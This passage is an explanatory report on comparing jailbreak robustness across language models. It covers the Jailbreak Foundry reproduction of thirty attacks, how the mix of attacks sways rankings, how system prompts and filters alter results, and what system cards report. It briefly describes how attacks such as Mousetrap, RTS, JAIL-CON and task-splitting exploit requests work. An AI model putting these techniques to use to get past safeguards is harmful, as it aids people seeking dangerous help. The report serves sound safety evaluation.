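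Fang and colleagues then tested each program under conditions close to those in the original paper, nearly always against GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates. Individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, so the average is close to zero mainly because these differences cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the average difference was about six points.

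The procedure also tried to correct shortfalls but not excesses. If a program fell more than ten points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it, but no agent did this for programs that scored too high. The repairs cut the average shortfall on six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average difference from the published rates would have been one or two points below zero.

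A rebuilt attack that outperforms the original isn't necessarily a faithful copy. The rebuilt SATA-MLM, which masks sensitive words and has the model fill them in, outperformed its original by the largest margin. Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to stronger retries, which make the rebuilt version a somewhat different attack.

Access to the original code can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In a test of five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the code. The gain ranged from about 5 points for two simpler attacks to 48.6 points for GTA, a multi-turn attack built on game-theory scenarios. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five because their rebuilt versions had done unusually well, so the average gain of about 20 points is probably larger than usual. Even so, if one team tested a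 model with GTA's original code and another tested an equally resistant model with a version rebuilt from the paper alone, the second model could look almost 50 points safer.

The success rate also depends on who or what does the rebuilding. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner with a different language model, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. Removing the planner altogether lowered it only to 94%, so a bad specification reduced the success rate more than having no specification.

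They also checked four of the programs against the original code by hand and found no change in how the attacks worked. Yet one of the four, the rewriting attack ReNeLLM, had scored 13.5 points above its published rate. Two reasonable versions of one attack can therefore differ by ten points or more, so a gap of that size between two papers is weak evidence that their target models differ.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

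For the main comparison, Fang and colleagues ran every attack on AdvBench requests with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the oldest and the two newest OpenAI models they tested.

| Model | Average success rate | Range over 30 attacks | Attacks that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% to 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% to 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% to 82% | 15 |

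GPT-3.5 Turbo was vulnerable to every attack, so its average success rate describes it fairly well. GPT-OSS-120B's average is much less informative, because two of the 30 attacks account for nearly half of it. Mousetrap, which disguises a request in several layers and gives the model steps for undoing them, succeeded 82% of the time. RTS, which presents the request as a crime report to analyse, succeeded 51.1% of the time. The other 28 attacks averaged about 5%, so a test without Mousetrap and RTS would have made the model seem resistant to almost everything.

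GPT-5.1 was vulnerable to different attacks. The two versions of JAIL-CON, which makes the model work on two tasks at once, succeeded 94% and 90% of the time, while DeepInception and TAP never succeeded. The stronger version succeeded on every request against Qwen3-14B but on none against GPT-OSS-120B.

Attacks using structured formats, such as code and equations, showed a similar split, averaging a 65.2% success rate on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. The group has only three attacks, but a 2.1% average means each scored below 7% on GPT-OSS-120B, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual attack.

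The evidence that the best type of search depends on the model is weaker. On GPT-4, attacks that refine their prompts using the target's responses averaged a 71.5% success rate, compared with 45.0% for attacks that use random sampling. On GPT-5.1, sampling attacks did better, with 50.9% compared with 26.8%. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps less when a model's refusals contain little information. However, only five attacks use sampling, and two of them are versions of JAIL-CON. The other three averaged about 23.5% on GPT-5.1, slightly below the attacks that use feedback. The reversal may therefore be due to GPT-5.1's weakness to JAIL-CON rather than to sampling in general.

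Each attack also ran with the settings from its own paper, so some used far more attempts and text than others. PAIR and GTA, for instance, needed many more tokens per request than ReNeLLM. This makes it hard to compare attacks with each other, but it matters less when comparing two models under the same attack.

The models in this test are no longer the strongest available. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and developers have since released models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The rates are therefore weak evidence about how current models would do, but better evidence that a model's average rate can hide a serious weakness.

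### How the mix of attacks decides the ranking

Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one thing depends on another. Here, how much safer one model is than another depends on the attack. An average over attacks then depends on how many attacks of each kind the tester includes. If $r_{m,a}$ is the success rate of attack $a$ on model $m$, and $w_a$ is the share of the test that uses that attack, the average is

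$$\bar r_m=\sum_a w_a\,r_{m,a}.$$

In an invented example, two models face three kinds of attack:

| Model | Role-play | Encoding | Code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 10% |

A test with four role-play, four encoding and four code attacks gives average success rates of 30% against A and 35% against B, so A looks safer. If the tester replaces one role-play attack and one encoding attack with two more code attacks, the average rises to 37.5% for A and falls to 28.75% for B. B now looks safer, although neither model has changed. If the test has equal numbers of role-play and encoding attacks, B looks safer once code attacks make up more than about 39% of the total.

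If every attack succeeded less often on model A than on model B, changing the mix of attacks could not reverse their ranking. A tester can check this by comparing the models one attack at a time.

Changing the mix of attacks can change the gap between two models' average success rates without changing their ranking. Structured formats make up a tenth of the attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, where GPT-5.1's average is about 20 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B's. If they made up half, the averages would be roughly 45% for GPT-5.1 and 6% for GPT-OSS-120B, nearly doubling the gap. Neither mix is the correct one, because Fang and colleagues selected the 30 attacks from papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, without trying to match what real attackers do.

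### Averages, worst cases and families

The average measures how a model would do against someone who picks attacks at random from the list. Few attackers do this, but averaging over a fixed list is a convenient way to check whether a new version of a model has become worse.

An attacker who knows which method works best on a model will use it, so the worst case, meaning the highest success rate of any attack, describes this situation better than the average does. In the invented example, A's worst case is 60% and B's is 50%, so B is safer by this measure even when the average favours A. The worst case seems the better guide for misuse that could do great harm, since one reliable attack is enough.

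The worst-case success rate can only rise as testers try more attacks, so a model that faced 30 attacks will tend to look worse than one that faced five. Chance also inflates it. If 30 attacks each had a true success rate of 10% and the tester used 50 requests, the highest measured rate would typically be around 20%. Repeating the strongest attack on new requests would correct for this. The worst-case rate can also be too low, because an attacker may try several attacks on the same request and need only one to work.

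Reporting each family separately shows the interaction. But a family average may be based on very few attacks, as the results for sampling show, so a report should give the number of attacks in each family and the range of their results. Publishing the whole grid, with the number of requests behind each rate, is most useful because readers can then calculate an average for whatever mix of attacks concerns them.

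### The same model in different products

Even a complete grid may compare more than the models, because each result also depends on the model's configuration.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the system prompt alone can matter. A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran before release. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to several models, without any jailbreak and without the extra filters it uses in production. It tested each model through the developer API with no system prompt, and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with the site's system prompt. The table converts the published rates of harmless responses into rates of harmful ones.

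| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Fable 5.1 did worst of the four without a system prompt and nearly tied for best with one. Its rate fell to less than a tenth, which Anthropic attributes to the safety instructions in the system prompt. The rate without a system prompt is relevant to someone building an app on the API, and the rate with one is relevant to a parent whose child uses claude.ai.

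Filters can also hide differences between models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions that shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its biological classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the weakness.

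A filter may also hand the conversation to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer queries on some sensitive topics, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions, but a jailbreak test consists largely of queries of the kind that trigger them. A tester could easily record Opus 4.8's results under Fable 5. Testers should log which model produced each answer whenever the service reveals it.

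Safeguards can change while a product keeps its name. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to service around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology queries after Anthropic changed its safeguards in August to reduce false alarms. Results from June, July and August could therefore describe three different systems called Fable 5. Anthropic announced these changes, but a provider can also change a filter or system prompt without announcing it. To reduce this risk, evaluators can test both models in the same week, record the dates, and repeat a small part of the test at the end to see whether the results have shifted.

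Answer length also affects measured success rates. A longer answer gives a judge more text in which to find something harmful, and a length limit that suits one model may cut another off before it reaches the harmful part. Using the same limit for both models is therefore not always fair, and it is better to set it high enough that neither model often reaches it.

### Attacks tuned on another model

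Testing two models with identical prompts can favour one of them if the prompts were tuned on the other. The prompts are then a transfer attack on the model they weren't tuned on, and will often work less well there.

When jailbreak prompts are tuned on one model and tested on another, the easiest way to find out whether the second model is more resistant is to run the test in both directions. For example, prompts tuned on model A might succeed 60% of the time on A and 20% on B, which makes B seem three times as safe. But if prompts tuned on B succeed 58% of the time on B and 18% on A, the two models are about equally resistant, and each set of prompts works best on the model it was tuned on.

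In *Jailbreak Foundry*, PAIR and TAP run a new search against each model, so every model faces prompts adapted to it. Sixteen of the 30 attacks build their prompt in one pass and don't adapt it to the target. Their designers had usually reported success on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. GPT-4o's high average attack success rate of 74.5% may partly reflect this selection. Newer models may also have an advantage because their developers could have trained them on published attacks.

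To compare two models, a tester can run adaptive searches from scratch on each, with the same limit on attempts. Fixed prompts are still useful for repeating a test with little compute, but they should come from several source models, preferably neither of the two being compared. The results for adaptive and fixed attacks belong in separate columns because they measure different things.

### What system cards and leaderboards report

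System cards contain some of the most recent results, but developers run different tests and don't always report a success rate. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes an automated test called rewind-attacker, which covers only cyberattacks. The attacker is a language model trained without safety restrictions. It can make up to 400 calls to the target, is told when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the session to try something else. A program checks whether the attack achieved a concrete goal on a test machine, which removes most of the doubt about whether an answer would work.

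Anthropic had changed the tasks since its previous card, so it reran the test on three older models, with eight runs for each. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. This is a sound comparison of the two products, since each ran with its own safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the underlying models are equally resistant.

The security company Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker. The attacker got useful information on 2 of 100 requests for information with both harmless and harmful uses (dual-use requests), and on none of 100 harmful requests. With only 100 requests, the true success rate on harmful ones could still be about 3%. The card doesn't give the number of attempts per request, so these results are hard to compare with others.

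A second team, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on tasks that required working exploits for known software flaws. It got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions, the testers split the task into harmless-looking pieces, had Fable 5.1 do some of them, and obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic doubts that Fable 5.1 contributed much, because it expects weaker models to get similar results on their own. These sessions could count as four jailbreaks or none, depending on the definition of success.

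People can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* recounts how an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a framework that rates a jailbreak's severity instead of counting successes. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic reports finding no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, but that result depends on how hard people looked and can't be converted into a success rate.

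OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides its tests differently, with separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreaks. In October 2026, OpenAI published another card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, on the models behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, both models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested. A lead at every budget is much better evidence than a lead at one, because rankings can change as the number of attempts grows.

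In the same card, GPT-6 Sol scores 99.99% on a test of whether it follows the right instructions when sources conflict. This tests prompt injection, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of jailbreak rates. OpenAI also used its GPT-Red method in testing and training, and a model may do better against an attacker it has trained with than against a new one.

The contents of *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the later card for GPT-6.2 discusses jailbreak robustness in two sections, with the real-time safeguards covered between them. Anyone quoting a figure from such a card should say whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its filters.

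Independent leaderboards avoid some of these problems because one organisation tests models from several developers. The hundredfold spread in jailbreak costs on the AI Security Leaderboard is unlikely to come only from small differences in testing. But cost estimates depend on the testers' skill and when they ran the tests.

The table shows which of these figures can reasonably be set side by side.

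| Figures | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 on rewind-attacker, in the newer card | Yes | Same tasks, attacker and number of runs; cyberattacks only |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-turn jailbreaks | Yes, at equal budgets | One developer reports both in one test |
| Four models on the AI Security Leaderboard | Yes, for the topics tested | One organisation estimated all four costs |
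| One Claude model in two successive cards | No | Anthropic updates its tests between cards |
| Gray Swan's result for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.1's average in *Jailbreak Foundry* | No | Different requests, attacks and safeguards |
| Anthropic's harmless-response rates and OpenAI's jailbreak results | No | One test uses plain requests and the other uses attacks |

Most sound comparisons are between models from one developer. They can show whether a new version has improved on the last one, but they seldom help a buyer choose between developers. The buyer would need to find an outside test that includes both products, or run one.

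### Before accepting that one model is safer

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between describing a result, generalising from it and passing judgement on it. "Model A had the lower rate in this test" only describes. "Model A would have the lower rate on other requests and attacks of this kind" generalises, so it needs a suitable sample. "Model A is safer" also assumes that the test measured what matters about safety. It is reasonable to accept the last claim if the evidence meets these conditions:

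- The claim names the exact versions, dates, system prompts and filters, and the kinds of harm tested.
- One team tested both models with the same requests, attack code, number of attempts and definition of success.
- Adaptive attacks ran from scratch on each model, and the fixed prompts didn't come from a search on only one of them.
- The safer model does better in nearly every family and in the worst case. If the families disagree, the claim states which mix of attacks it assumes.
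- The gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs, and people have checked the judge's verdicts on both models.
- The report includes both models' results on plain harmful requests and on harmless ones, so that a model doesn't get credit for refusing everything.
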